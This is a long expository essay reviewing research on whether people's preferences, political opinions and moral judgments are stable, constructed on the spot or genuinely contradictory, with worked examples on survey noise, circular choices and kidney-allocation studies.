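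The neuroscientist Tristan Bekinschtein objects on different grounds. In *The Mind Is Flat*, a review of the book, he writes that his memories form his desires and that unconscious biases define who he is. Chater can accept the part about memory, since he thinks people improvise by drawing on what they have thought and done before. That would explain why Joan and her brother improvise different answers about their father. But if each person has a large and distinctive store of memories, a modeller has something lasting to copy, even if none of it is a belief or a desire until the person uses it.

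### Whether experience uncovers stable preferences

Plott drew nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments like his own. In the 1990s he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which is that people respond impulsively to unfamiliar choices but find out what they want through practice, feedback and having something at stake. If so, reversals are mistakes people make when they are new to a kind of choice.

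Market experiments give him some support. Slovic himself reports that Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, and another pair of researchers eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that Cox and Grether reduced reversals.

Even if the inconsistency disappeared completely, that wouldn't show that the traders had discovered anything, because the student, like people who make both popular choices in Allais's puzzle, could have become consistent by changing either answer. A better test would randomly assign people to markets with different starting prices. The groups should end up with similar rankings on average if practice uncovers preferences that people already have, but their rankings might remain different if practice helps to create those preferences.

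The evidence that familiarity makes people's answers more stable is more convincing. In Zaller and Feldman's interviews, the least politically aware people made 2.3 relevant remarks about government services on average, and the most aware made 4.7. Someone with more considerations in mind has a larger sample to average, so her answers should vary less. *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021) cites earlier work in which people's ratings became more precise simply from rating the same things again.

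Lee and Holyoak's own experiments complicate this. People rated 100 snacks for how much they would like each one every day, how pleasurable it was and how nutritious it was. They then chose between pairs of snacks and rated them all again. The ratings of the two snacks in a pair moved apart, in favour of the one chosen. This happened even for nutrition, a matter of fact that choosing a snack could not change. Some of this movement is a statistical artefact, because a snack that someone underrated the first time is likely to be rated higher the second time. But other researchers found larger shifts in people who made their choices before the second rating than in people who made them after it.

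A steady preference may result from earlier constructions. Perhaps Joan once picked tea over coffee for no particular reason, thought slightly better of tea afterwards, and picked it more readily the next time. After thirty years she prefers tea however the question is worded. A modeller can record that preference without knowing whether she discovered it or made it up, because she now has it either way. The construction view is therefore much more damaging to models of what people think about new questions than to models of what they have decided many times.

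### Modelling how a person answers

If people construct many of their answers, it is natural to model how they do it. The modeller needs to know what the person has in mind, what the question adds, and how the form of the answer changes the weight the person gives to each consideration. For the student with the roulette bets, two rules explain much of what he did. When he names a price, he multiplies the prize by his rough chance of winning. When he chooses, he takes the bet he is more likely to win. The first rule gives a price of just under 400 points for the safe bet and about 533 for the risky one, close to the 500, 650 and 550 he named. The second predicts his choice. The rules are compatible even though they produce contradictory preferences, and a modeller could test both on bets the student hasn't seen.

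We can learn something about a person's values from such a model, but less than we might want. The student wanted points and disliked losing them whichever way Lichtenstein asked, and people in the road-safety study presumably cared about both lives and money. But how much of one they would give up for the other depended on the method. If there is no further fact about that trade-off, Joan has no real figure for the river that we could estimate with a margin of error. An accurate record would say that she cares about the river and would name anything from, say, £5 to £60 depending on the question.

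A £20 parking fine in the previous question might have led Joan to say £20, just as sitting at her desk might make her stricter with Daniel. She might care about the river because her father used to fish there and because children swim in it. Predicting her answers well won't be enough to distinguish these reasons from the effect of the fine, since the fine may predict her answers better.

Slovic and two colleagues suggested that people who design surveys about the environment should stop acting as archaeologists and become architects, helping the public build "a defensible expression of value". An interviewer might take Joan through what a cleaner river would mean for fish, swimmers and her own tax bill, and ask her to weigh each. She might then settle on £35 and be able to explain why. That figure would be hers in a way that the £20 never was, but it would be new, and the interviewer would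 have helped to produce it.

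## Whether people really hold contradictory beliefs

If people make up many of their answers on the spot, someone who gives two contradictory answers may believe only one of them, or neither. A consistent model of her beliefs omits a contradiction only if she believes both, so it matters how much apparent contradiction remains once researchers measure beliefs carefully.

### Opinions that seem disorganised

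Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that most people's political opinions have little organisation. He compared American voters with candidates for Congress in 1958 on "constraint", his term for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. On a scale from 0 (one opinion doesn't help predict another) to 1 (it predicts the other perfectly), the average link between two domestic issues was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the voters.

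Opinions can have low constraint without being inconsistent. A voter who wants federal money for schools but not for housing may disagree with her party, but she isn't contradicting herself. Converse thought people learn which opinions go together more from other people than from logic. He mentions the Shakers, a religious community who dressed plainly and withdrew from the world, as the Amish do, but prized new technology and built an early washing machine. This surprised visitors who knew the Amish, though plain dress and new technology don't contradict each other.

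Converse describes one pattern that looks more like real contradiction. Other researchers had found that Americans widely supported general principles of freedom and tolerance but were much less supportive when asked about particular cases. He thought that people sincerely held both opinions and didn't see that the principle applied to the case, much as Lewis had never considered his beliefs about the street and the railway together. That may be right, although a person can also accept a principle and think it has exceptions.

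Converse also used repeated interviews with the same voters, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. People's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answer should have been the better predictor. On a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, the answers almost perfectly fitted a model with two groups, one with firm opinions that never changed and one that answered at random.

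On that model, 30% of people must have firm opinions for 13 in 20 to repeat their answers. That 30% always repeat their answers, and half of the other 70% do so by chance, which makes 65% in all. The 70% would have no beliefs about the issue, so they would not have contradictory ones.

But a very different public would produce the same figures. Suppose everyone has a real leaning and gives the answer that fits it 77% of the time. The chance that someone gives the same answer twice is then 0.77² + 0.23², which is also about 65%. A third interview wouldn't distinguish the two publics, because in both, just under half of people would give the same answer all three times. It would take a fourth interview to begin to separate them. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) cites the results of Hill and Kriesi's analysis of four-interview data, which were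 closer to Converse's view.

### Averaging out the errors

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) replied to Converse that much of the instability in people's answers comes from the questions. When a question is vague, or a person's view falls between two of the available answers, chance can push their answer up or down. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel when a researcher averages the answers to several questions on the same subject.

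Errors in survey answers can make people look fickle even when their opinions never change. If real differences of opinion on economic policy and error each add a variance of 1 to the answers to any one question, the correlation between people's answers in two interviews is only 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging four such questions cuts the error variance to 1/4 and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Averaging ten raises it to 0.91. Ansolabehere and his co-authors found that averaging made real survey answers much more stable too, and concluded that most people have stable opinions on broad subjects.

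Freeder and colleagues found a smaller rise. Over six sets of interviews, the average correlation rose from 0.45 for one economic question to 0.62 when four were averaged. It would have reached 0.77 if the four questions had measured a single fixed opinion with independent errors. They also point out that averaging reduces randomness from any source. If Joan answers from whichever considerations come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman think, averaging her answers will produce a steadier score even if every question is perfectly clear.

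Averaging can also hide real conflict. Someone who wants very high taxes on the rich and no public health insurance will look like a moderate on average, and a model that kept only the average would wrongly predict moderate answers to both questions. Freeder and colleagues note that people who know little about politics often combine extreme opinions from both sides.

Freeder and colleagues tested whether people's answers changed because the questions were vague or because their opinions were unstable. They compared people who could say which party or candidate was further to the left on each issue with people who couldn't. When they averaged answers to four questions, the correlation between interviews was 0.82 for people who placed the parties correctly on all four issues and 0.34 for people who did so on none. If vague questions were the only cause, both groups should have struggled with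 them. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues.

The same question may still be vaguer to someone who doesn't follow politics, so unclear questions may explain some of the instability in people's answers. This result also doesn't show that knowing the parties' positions makes opinions stable, since people who already care about an issue may be the ones who learn where the parties stand. Even people who couldn't say where the parties stood had moderately stable views on abortion, which they could judge without knowing much about politics.

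### What later panels add

Researchers have since tried to separate lasting changes of opinion from temporary ones. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analyzed 183 questions that a large American survey asked the same people three times over about four years. Some questions appeared in several rounds of the survey, which gave them 536 sets of answers. For each set, they compared a model in which people depart temporarily from a fixed baseline with one in which changes last. The fixed-baseline model fitted better in 71% of cases and the lasting-change model in 16%, with the rest unclear. Gun ownership was one of the few items that showed lasting change in every round, as we would expect, because people usually keep a gun for years.

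People's answers can be very unstable even if they have a fixed baseline, since the departures from it can be large. A fixed baseline also doesn't rule out change over a lifetime. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) describes growing evidence from longer studies that people's attitudes shift after major life transitions.

*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) draws on 59 surveys and finds that the usual explanations, unclear preferences and poor questions, don't account for most of the instability in people's answers. The instability barely fell when people knew what they preferred and the questions were good. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the tests included four experiments that randomly gave people either old questions or versions rewritten to follow current best practice. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability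 to randomness in people themselves.

Constraint may have increased since Converse's time. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue that public opinion is more stable and coherent than researchers have claimed. But Coppock and Green (2022) conclude that ordinary voters' opinions are still only weakly correlated across policy areas, and much less correlated than politicians' opinions.

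None of this is good evidence that people hold contradictory beliefs. If Joan says in March that she wants more public spending and in June that she wants less, she may lean one way but vary randomly in her answers, have no opinion, or have changed her mind. To show that she holds contradictory beliefs, a researcher would need evidence that she held both at the same time.

### Contradictory conspiracy theories

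Psychologists seemed to have found evidence of contradictory beliefs among people who believe conspiracy theories. In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton asked 137 British students how far they agreed with various theories about Princess Diana's death. Students who agreed more that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her also tended to agree more that she had faked her own death (a correlation of 0.25). In a second study, students who found it more believable that Osama bin Laden had died before the American raid on his compound also tended to find it more believable that he was still alive. Wood and colleagues suggested that people who think the authorities are hiding something will find any rival to the official story more believable, even if the rivals contradict each other.

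These correlations don't show that any student believed two contradictory theories. Average agreement that Diana had faked her death was only 1.52 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the bin Laden study, the score for each theory combined agreement with ratings of how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering it was. Someone can find two contradictory theories worth considering without believing both, as a detective might with two suspects.

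A positive correlation can arise even when nobody agrees with both theories. Suppose ten people rate two theories about Diana from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Number of people | What they think happened | "She was murdered" | "She faked her death" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | An accident | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Murder | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | A faked death | 2 | 4 |

The average rating for each theory is 1.8. The six people who think it was an accident rate both theories below that, which is enough to produce a correlation of 0.41. (Multiplying each person's distances from the two averages and adding up the results gives 5.6. The squared distances for either theory add up to 13.6, and 5.6/13.6 = 0.41.) Without those six people, the correlation is −1.

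van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested this explanation with 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. They asked people about pairs of contradictory theories, and also whether they believed the official account. The overall correlation was 0.40, close to the one in the table. Among people who believed the official account it was 0.43, but among people who rejected it, it was −0.13. When one theory in the pair implied that somebody was dead and the other that he or she was alive, it was −0.25.

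The negative correlations may not mean that believing one theory makes people reject the other. People often reject an official account because they accept some alternative, so few of those who reject it will also reject both theories. That alone can make their ratings of the two theories negatively correlated. Counting the people who agreed with both theories is more informative. Van Prooijen and colleagues found some, but not many. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally*, van Prooijen calls such people "the exceptions, not the rule".

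Dutch people who rejected the official account of climate change were the one clear exception to the general pattern. Those who agreed more strongly that climate change was happening without human influence also agreed more strongly that it wasn't happening (a correlation of 0.33). Some of them may have believed both claims, but others may have agreed with anything that expressed their distrust of climate scientists.

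Uncertainty can also explain why someone gives two rival theories similar ratings. If Joan is sure that the official account of a death is false, she might think there's a 45% chance that a spy did it and the same chance that a business rival did. She might then call both theories plausible, and her figures would be consistent. Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019), in *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, therefore distinguished theories that can't both be true from theories that probably aren't both true, and added interviews to their survey. The philosopher Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, had also criticised the original claim before van Prooijen and colleagues tested it.

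### Agreeing with whatever the survey states

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Suppose that 20 people in 100 believe a rumour, 70 don't, and the other 10 agree with any statement. A survey that asks people whether they agree with the rumour will count 30 believers when there are only 20. If the survey also includes a second rumour that contradicts the first, those 10 people will agree with both and appear to hold contradictory beliefs.

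Researchers can estimate the bias by giving one random half of the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Hill and Roberts (2023) did this with political rumours and found that, for some rumours, the bias could raise the apparent number of believers by about half. The effect is much smaller in surveys that recruit careful respondents, so some of the bias probably comes from people who click through without reading the questions.

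Wood and colleagues checked whether students were agreeing with every statement by including the statement that Diana's death was an accident. Students who agreed with it tended to disagree that rogue agents had killed her (a correlation of −0.75), so most weren't agreeing with everything. But a few careless students could still have contributed to a correlation as small as 0.25. A better survey would make people choose between the theories, with "I don't know" as an option.

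### Old intuitions and new knowledge

The best evidence that conflicting ideas coexist in one mind comes from people who have learned some science. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012), in *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions*, asked university students to judge statements true or false as quickly as they could. Science and untrained intuition agree on some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", but disagree on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", because the sun appears to move. The students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed, across ten subjects including evolution, germs, heat and fractions.

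The students' slower responses suggest that they kept their earlier intuitions after learning science. Difficulty alone is a less likely explanation, because the statements in each comparison involved similar concepts. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) found that even professional physical scientists, when they had to answer quickly, accepted more unscientific claims that natural things exist for a purpose, such as the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe.

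But something can slow a person down without being a belief. If the word "red" appears in blue ink, people take longer to name the colour of the ink, because they can't help reading the word. None of them believes that the ink is red. The idea that the sun moves may affect the students in the same way, as an impulse they have to overcome before giving the answer they believe. Shtulman's *Conflicted*, a book about "contradictory beliefs", extends the subject from facts to values such as compassion and obligation. It is just as important there to know whether someone holds two conflicting values, or holds one and only feels an impulse toward the other.

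### Two explanations of one illness

People who explain illness in both natural and supernatural terms often do so calmly and at length, so haste can't account for their answers. Legare and Gelman (2008), in *Bewitchment, Biology, or Both*, interviewed children and adults in South African communities where people knew about viruses and many also believed in witchcraft. Adults who understood how AIDS spreads still often accepted that witchcraft could cause it.

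Many of these explanations are compatible, however. Someone might say that a virus causes AIDS and that a witch led the victim to an infected partner. The virus explains how the victim fell ill, and the witch explains why it happened to that person rather than to someone else. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described the same reasoning among the Azande of central Africa in 1937. When a granary collapsed on people sitting under it, the Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they blamed witchcraft for its falling while those people were there. The witchcraft explanation may be false, but it doesn't contradict the one about termites.

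The conflict would be clearer if someone said in a clinic that only a virus can cause the illness, and said at home that a witch can cause it without a virus. There is some evidence that settings have this kind of effect. Harris and Giménez (2005) told Spanish children stories about a grandparent's death and asked what still worked afterwards. When the story mentioned a priest rather than a doctor, the children more often said that the grandparent could still think and feel. But some of them may have meant that the body stops and the soul continues, which is consistent.

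### Mixed feelings and automatic reactions

Ambivalence is common and can look like contradiction. Joan may think a care home would be good for her father because he would be safe, and bad because he would hate it. These beliefs don't contradict each other, since both can be true. A single scale from "very bad" to "very good" would put her in the middle, along with people who don't care. Psychologists therefore often ask people to rate separately how good and how bad they think something is. One formula takes the average of the two ratings and subtracts the gap between them. If Joan rates the home 4 for good and 4 for bad, she scores 4 for ambivalence, while someone who rates it 1 and 1 scores 1.

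Ambivalence might also explain some changing answers, though studies of whether ambivalent attitudes are less stable have had mixed results. Agerberg and Christensen let people say how unsure they were of their opinions and interviewed them three times over a year. The opinions that people were less sure of changed more and were easier to change by persuasion. A faithful model would record how unsure an ambivalent person is, as well as her reasons on each side.

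Implicit measures are designed to detect attitudes from fast reactions rather than from what people say. In the best-known one, the Implicit Association Test, people sort faces and words with two keys. If Joan sorts faster when old faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words, the test gives her a negative score for old people, even if she says she thinks equally well of old and young people.

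These scores are too unreliable to show much about Joan in particular. Gawronski and colleagues (2017) gave people several tests twice, one or two months apart. The average correlation between the two occasions was 0.54 for implicit measures and 0.75 for questionnaires. With that reliability, the two kinds of measure would correlate at only about 0.64 (the square root of 0.54 × 0.75) even if they measured exactly the same attitude. Hofmann and colleagues (2005) found an average correlation of only 0.24 between the Implicit Association Test and what people say, so measurement error probably doesn't fully explain the low correlation. But the test measures how readily one thing brings another to mind, so Joan might associate old age with unpleasant words because her father is ill, without believing anything bad about old people.

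### How to tell a belief from an impulse

Someone who seems to hold two contradictory beliefs may hold only one, along with an impulse they reject. Suppose Joan says on a first-aid course that antibiotics don't work on colds, because viruses cause colds, but she wants antibiotics when she has a cold herself. She may also believe they would help, or she may only have an urge to take something. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could give people plenty of time to think and see whether they still rely on both ideas.

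The researcher could question Joan both while she is on the course and when she is at home with a cold, with no time limit. He could ask her to bet on whether a patient who took antibiotics would recover from a cold sooner than one who didn't, because she might want the tablets just in case while putting the chance that they work at 5%. He could also ask about something she hasn't considered, such as whether antibiotics would help Daniel's flu, which is also caused by a virus. She could have learned the answer about colds by rote, whereas people draw further conclusions from what they believe.

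He should also return to each setting at least once. If Joan's answers changed only once, she might have changed her mind, but if they changed back each time he did, they would be much harder to explain without two beliefs.

| What Joan has | Her hurried answers | Her unhurried answers and bets |
|---|---|---|
| Two held beliefs | May differ between the course and home | Differ between the course and home, and change back when she returns |
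| One belief and a rejected impulse | Slow, and sometimes wrong | Fit the same belief in both places |
| No settled belief | Vary | Vary even in the same place |

The visits would need to be far apart, with other questions in between, because asking about related beliefs can itself make people more consistent. Converse describes an experiment in which McGuire scattered the steps of simple logical arguments through a long questionnaire. The students weren't told that the statements were connected, but a week later their answers were more consistent. If Joan's two beliefs merged in this way during the test, the researcher might conclude that she had always had only one.

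## Whether inconsistent choices are noise or real conflict

Suppose Joan picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Her preferences may really run in a circle, in which case no single ranking describes her. But she may have a ranking and have made a mistake, or she may have had a different ranking each time she chose. In either of those cases, a modeller could describe her accurately using consistent rankings and an account of how her choices vary. (Preference reversals can't settle the matter, because they compare two ways of asking. Here Joan is always choosing between two options.)

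### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for circular preferences comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, each offering a chance to win a cash prize. In 2007 dollars, the riskiest offered a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00, and the safest offered an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Each step toward the safest gamble added a 1 in 24 chance of winning and took $1.40 off the prize. Tversky thought that some people would ignore such a small difference in the odds and choose the bigger prize at every step, but would choose the safest gamble over the riskiest because that difference in the odds was too big to ignore.

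Tversky tested eight students, whom he had picked from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Their choices between the same two gambles varied, so Tversky counted the one a student chose more than half the time as preferred. By this rule, some students had circular preferences.

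Hundreds of later papers cited this result. Far fewer cited a 1985 reanalysis in which Iverson and Falmagne found that chance could explain all but one of the students' circular choices.

### Rankings that change from day to day

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that the majority rule was itself a mistake, because it can indicate a circle of preferences where none exists. They imagine a professor who always meets her student at whichever place is nearest to where she has been teaching. Joan might choose cafés in the same way, picking the nearer one whenever her brother offers her two of the three cafés x, y and z.

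| Where Joan is coming from | Share of days | Her ranking that day |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 40% | x, y, z |
| Home | 30% | y, z, x |
| Her father's house | 30% | z, x, y |

Joan ranks x over y on 70% of days, y over z on 70%, and z over x on 60%. The preferences she holds on most days form a cycle, even though her ranking on each day is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in 1785 for groups of voters, whose majority votes can form a cycle even when each voter has a consistent ranking.

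Regenwetter and colleagues preferred to ask whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce a person's choices. If one can, the choices must satisfy this inequality, where P stands for how often the person chooses the first option over the second:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose Joan gets a point on any day when she ranks x over y and another if she ranks y over z, but loses a point if she ranks x over z. She could score two only by ranking x over y and y over z but not x over z, which would break transitivity. So she scores at most one on any day, and her average can't be more than one. Her café choices give 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.0, which is exactly the limit. Someone who always chose x over y, y over z and z over x would score 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

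The test can also fail people whom the majority rule would pass. Suppose someone chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z 70% of the time. Their majority choices rank x first, y second and z third. But the first two figures minus the third come to 1.1, and no mixture of rankings can give more than 1.

Five gambles give 20 inequalities of this kind to check. Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 sets of choices from other studies, which pooled many people's answers, and found four significant violations, about as many as a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would be expected to produce by chance.

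They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, and added two sets of gambles, one with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Two of the 54 results (three sets for each of 18 students) violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student.

Counting circles alone would have given a different impression. The student who failed the test made 29 circular sets of three choices with one group of gambles and 46 with another, but a student who passed made 55. Someone who hardly cares which gamble they get and tosses a coin for each of three pairs will produce a circle a quarter of the time.

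### What the percentages leave out

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for circular preferences was weak, but objected that the new test could miss them. Suppose someone chooses between all three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose x over y, y over z and z over x, and in the other 34 they reverse all three choices. Every round is circular, but the proportions give 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which passes the test. To detect this, a researcher has to look at which choices the person made in the same round.

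The test can also make the opposite error. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe someone who always ranks x over y over z but sometimes chooses wrongly. If this person errs 5% of the time when choosing between x and y or between y and z, and 25% of the time when choosing between x and z, the total is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, and the person fails the test despite never having a circular preference.

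Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that every choice is a fresh draw from the same mixture of rankings. If it were, rounds far apart should be as similar as neighbouring rounds. But for 15 of the 18 students in the 2011 experiment, rounds further apart were less alike. Their preferences, or their ways of choosing, seem to have drifted during the experiment.

Birnbaum assumes that people have fixed preferences within a round but make errors, and he estimates the error rate by asking each question twice. If someone makes an error 10% of the time, their two answers will differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. So if 18% of answers change within a round, the error rate is probably about 10%, and a researcher can calculate how many circular choices such errors would cause. In a study of 327 people who chose between gambles like Tversky's, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that only about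 1% truly had circular preferences among a set of three gambles.

Birnbaum nevertheless suspects that a few of Tversky's students did choose in circles. Experimenters usually show the odds as slices of a pie, and two slices of nearly the same size can look identical. A student who couldn't see the difference would take the bigger prize. If so, the circle came from the limits of the student's eyesight, and a modeller can't infer from it that the student wanted conflicting things.

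### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to try to separate preferences from errors. People usually choose quickly and reliably when they much prefer one option, and slowly and erratically when the options seem nearly equal. Errors therefore tend to be slow. If circles were mostly errors, most should include at least one slow choice.

Their method shows that Joan prefers x to y only if she chose x at least as often as y within every time limit. Suppose she chooses x 12 times out of 20. Within one second she has chosen x five times and y twice, and within two seconds x nine times and y five times. If x also leads at every other limit, the method classifies her as preferring x. If y had led within one second, the method would have given no result, even though she chose x more often overall.

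The reasoning is that the faster she chose, the more strongly she was leaning. If x leads at every time limit, then for any strength of leaning, she leaned at least that strongly towards x more often than towards y, so her average leaning must favour x. Errors cancel out of the average if they push her equally in both directions overall.

Joan's choice of cafés shows how this method avoids mistaking a changing ranking for a circle. Suppose each place higher in her ranking makes a café one point more attractive to her. Between x and z, z is ahead by one point on 60% of days, and x by two points on the other 40%. She picks z more often, but on average she leans slightly towards x. Her quickest choices come on the two-point days and are all for x, so the method won't imply that she prefers z, and it won't produce a circle.

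Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments with gambles similar to Tversky's, one with 60 people and the other with 30. They considered every loop, meaning every set of gambles among which someone's preferences could in principle run in a circle. For the average person, they could identify all the preferences in 21% of the loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of those loops, 19% in the first experiment and 14% in the second were circular. These circular loops made up only about 4% and 7% of all loops, but some of the loops whose preferences they couldn't fully identify may also have been circular.

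One participant in the second experiment chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 on 65% of occasions, and the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 on 90%. But the same person chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one on 60%. This reverses Tversky's pattern, because the participant usually gave up $25 for slightly better odds but usually took the extra $50 when the difference in odds was twice as large. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the most common circular choices involved small trade-offs like these, which people accepted one at a time but not combined.

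They conclude that no theory combining transitive preferences with errors can explain these circles. This is the best evidence so far that some circular preferences are real, but it isn't quite conclusive. Their theorem applies to a person's true choice frequencies and speeds, which 20 choices per pair can only roughly estimate. The 60% in the last example is 12 choices out of 20, and someone tossing a coin would get at least 12 heads a quarter of the time, though heads would less often lead at every time limit. People may also choose quickly for reasons unrelated to how much they want something, such as recognising a gamble they have seen before.

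In the second experiment, the share of identified loops that were circular also varied widely between people, from none to half. A modeller would do better to test whether each person has a ranking than to assume that everyone does or that nobody does.

### The same moral question a week later

We don't expect Joan to have a reason for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but we do expect one if she says on Monday that it is wrong to sacrifice one person to save five and on Tuesday that it isn't. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether people meet this expectation. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to prevent five, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether the person should do it. Six to eight days later, the same people rated the same dilemmas, with the characters' names changed to make their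 earlier answers harder to remember.

The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. In the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push a man into its path, 48% of people changed their rating, but only 10% moved from one side of the scale to the other. In another dilemma, 56% changed their rating and 20% switched sides.

Some of these people may have thought about the dilemma during the week and found a good reason to change their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that philosophers would welcome such changes. But researchers can't tell a considered change from random variation with only two answers per person, so they need to ask each person many times.

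### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. People took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Most pairs were new, but six appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work after the transplant, and weight.

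In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and people gave their usual answer to them at least 99% of the time. The other three were controversial. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. People split almost evenly on this pair, and on average each person gave their usual answer only 86% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any pair.

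Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. After each choice, people had to confirm which patient they were giving the kidney to, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds on the pair above, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual ones. The inconsistency wasn't simply due to the number of details to keep in mind, because one of the easy pairs also differed in all five respects.

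A later and larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed responses from 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Each session again had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session. The patients now differed in eight ways, including child dependents, past violent crimes and drinking.

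The researchers designed the repeated pairs to vary in difficulty. In the easiest, seven of the eight details favoured the same patient. In the hardest, four favoured one patient and four favoured the other. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and they did so more on pairs with more trade-offs. (These figures understate how often two answers disagree. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time.)

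Keswani and colleagues also used each person's other choices to estimate how difficult that person found each pair. People's choices were less stable on the pairs estimated to be more difficult for them. Part of that link may come from the way difficulty was estimated. If someone chooses erratically, a model fitted to their choices will give little weight to any detail, so every pair will look like a close call. But this problem doesn't affect the comparison between the pairs that the researchers had designed in advance to be easy or hard.

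### Why close calls produce different answers

Both kidney studies used a logistic model of choice, which shows how someone with fixed values can keep changing their answer. The model gives each patient a score by adding up points for their details. If patient A's score is *d* points higher than patient B's, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

Suppose Joan gives a patient 0.1 points for each year of life gained, 1 point for each dependent and 0.2 points for each year of waiting, and ignores everything else. In the controversial pair above, patient A scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and patient B scores 2 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.6. A is only 0.4 points ahead, so Joan will choose A about 60% of the time. In one of the easy pairs, patient A would gain 20 years, has two dependents and has waited five years, while patient B would gain five years, has no dependents and has waited three. A scores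 5 and B scores 1.1, so Joan will choose A 98% of the time.

| Lead in points | How often Joan chooses the leader | How often two of her answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 48% |
| 1.8 | 86% | 24% |
| 3.9 | 98% | 4% |

The points Joan gives for a dependent or a year of life never change. She almost always makes the same choice on one pair and splits nearly evenly on the other only because the two options in the second pair score almost the same. A model with one consistent set of values can therefore be faithful to someone whose answers vary a good deal, as long as it predicts how often she will give each answer. The model doesn't explain why her answers vary. She might be distracted or in a different mood, or she might think of the dependent first on one day and the waiting list first on another.

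Near-ties are the most informative questions a modeller can ask. Almost everyone gives the kidney to patient A in the easy pair, so that answer reveals little about how Joan weighs a dependent against ten years of life. To find out, the modeller has to ask her about near-ties, even though her answers to them are the least reliable.

### Whether the values themselves drift

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched about 80% of the time when both sessions were with the same person, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for sessions with two different people.

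Some disagreement between sessions is inevitable, because 60 answers aren't enough to work out exactly how a person chooses. To allow for this, the researchers simulated participants who followed fixed rules without error, and found that models of their sessions agreed about 88% of the time. They took the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that real people change how they decide. But the simulated participants never wavered when two options were nearly tied. A real person with fixed values and some randomness in their choices would also score below 88%, so the gap alone doesn't show that anyone's values changed.

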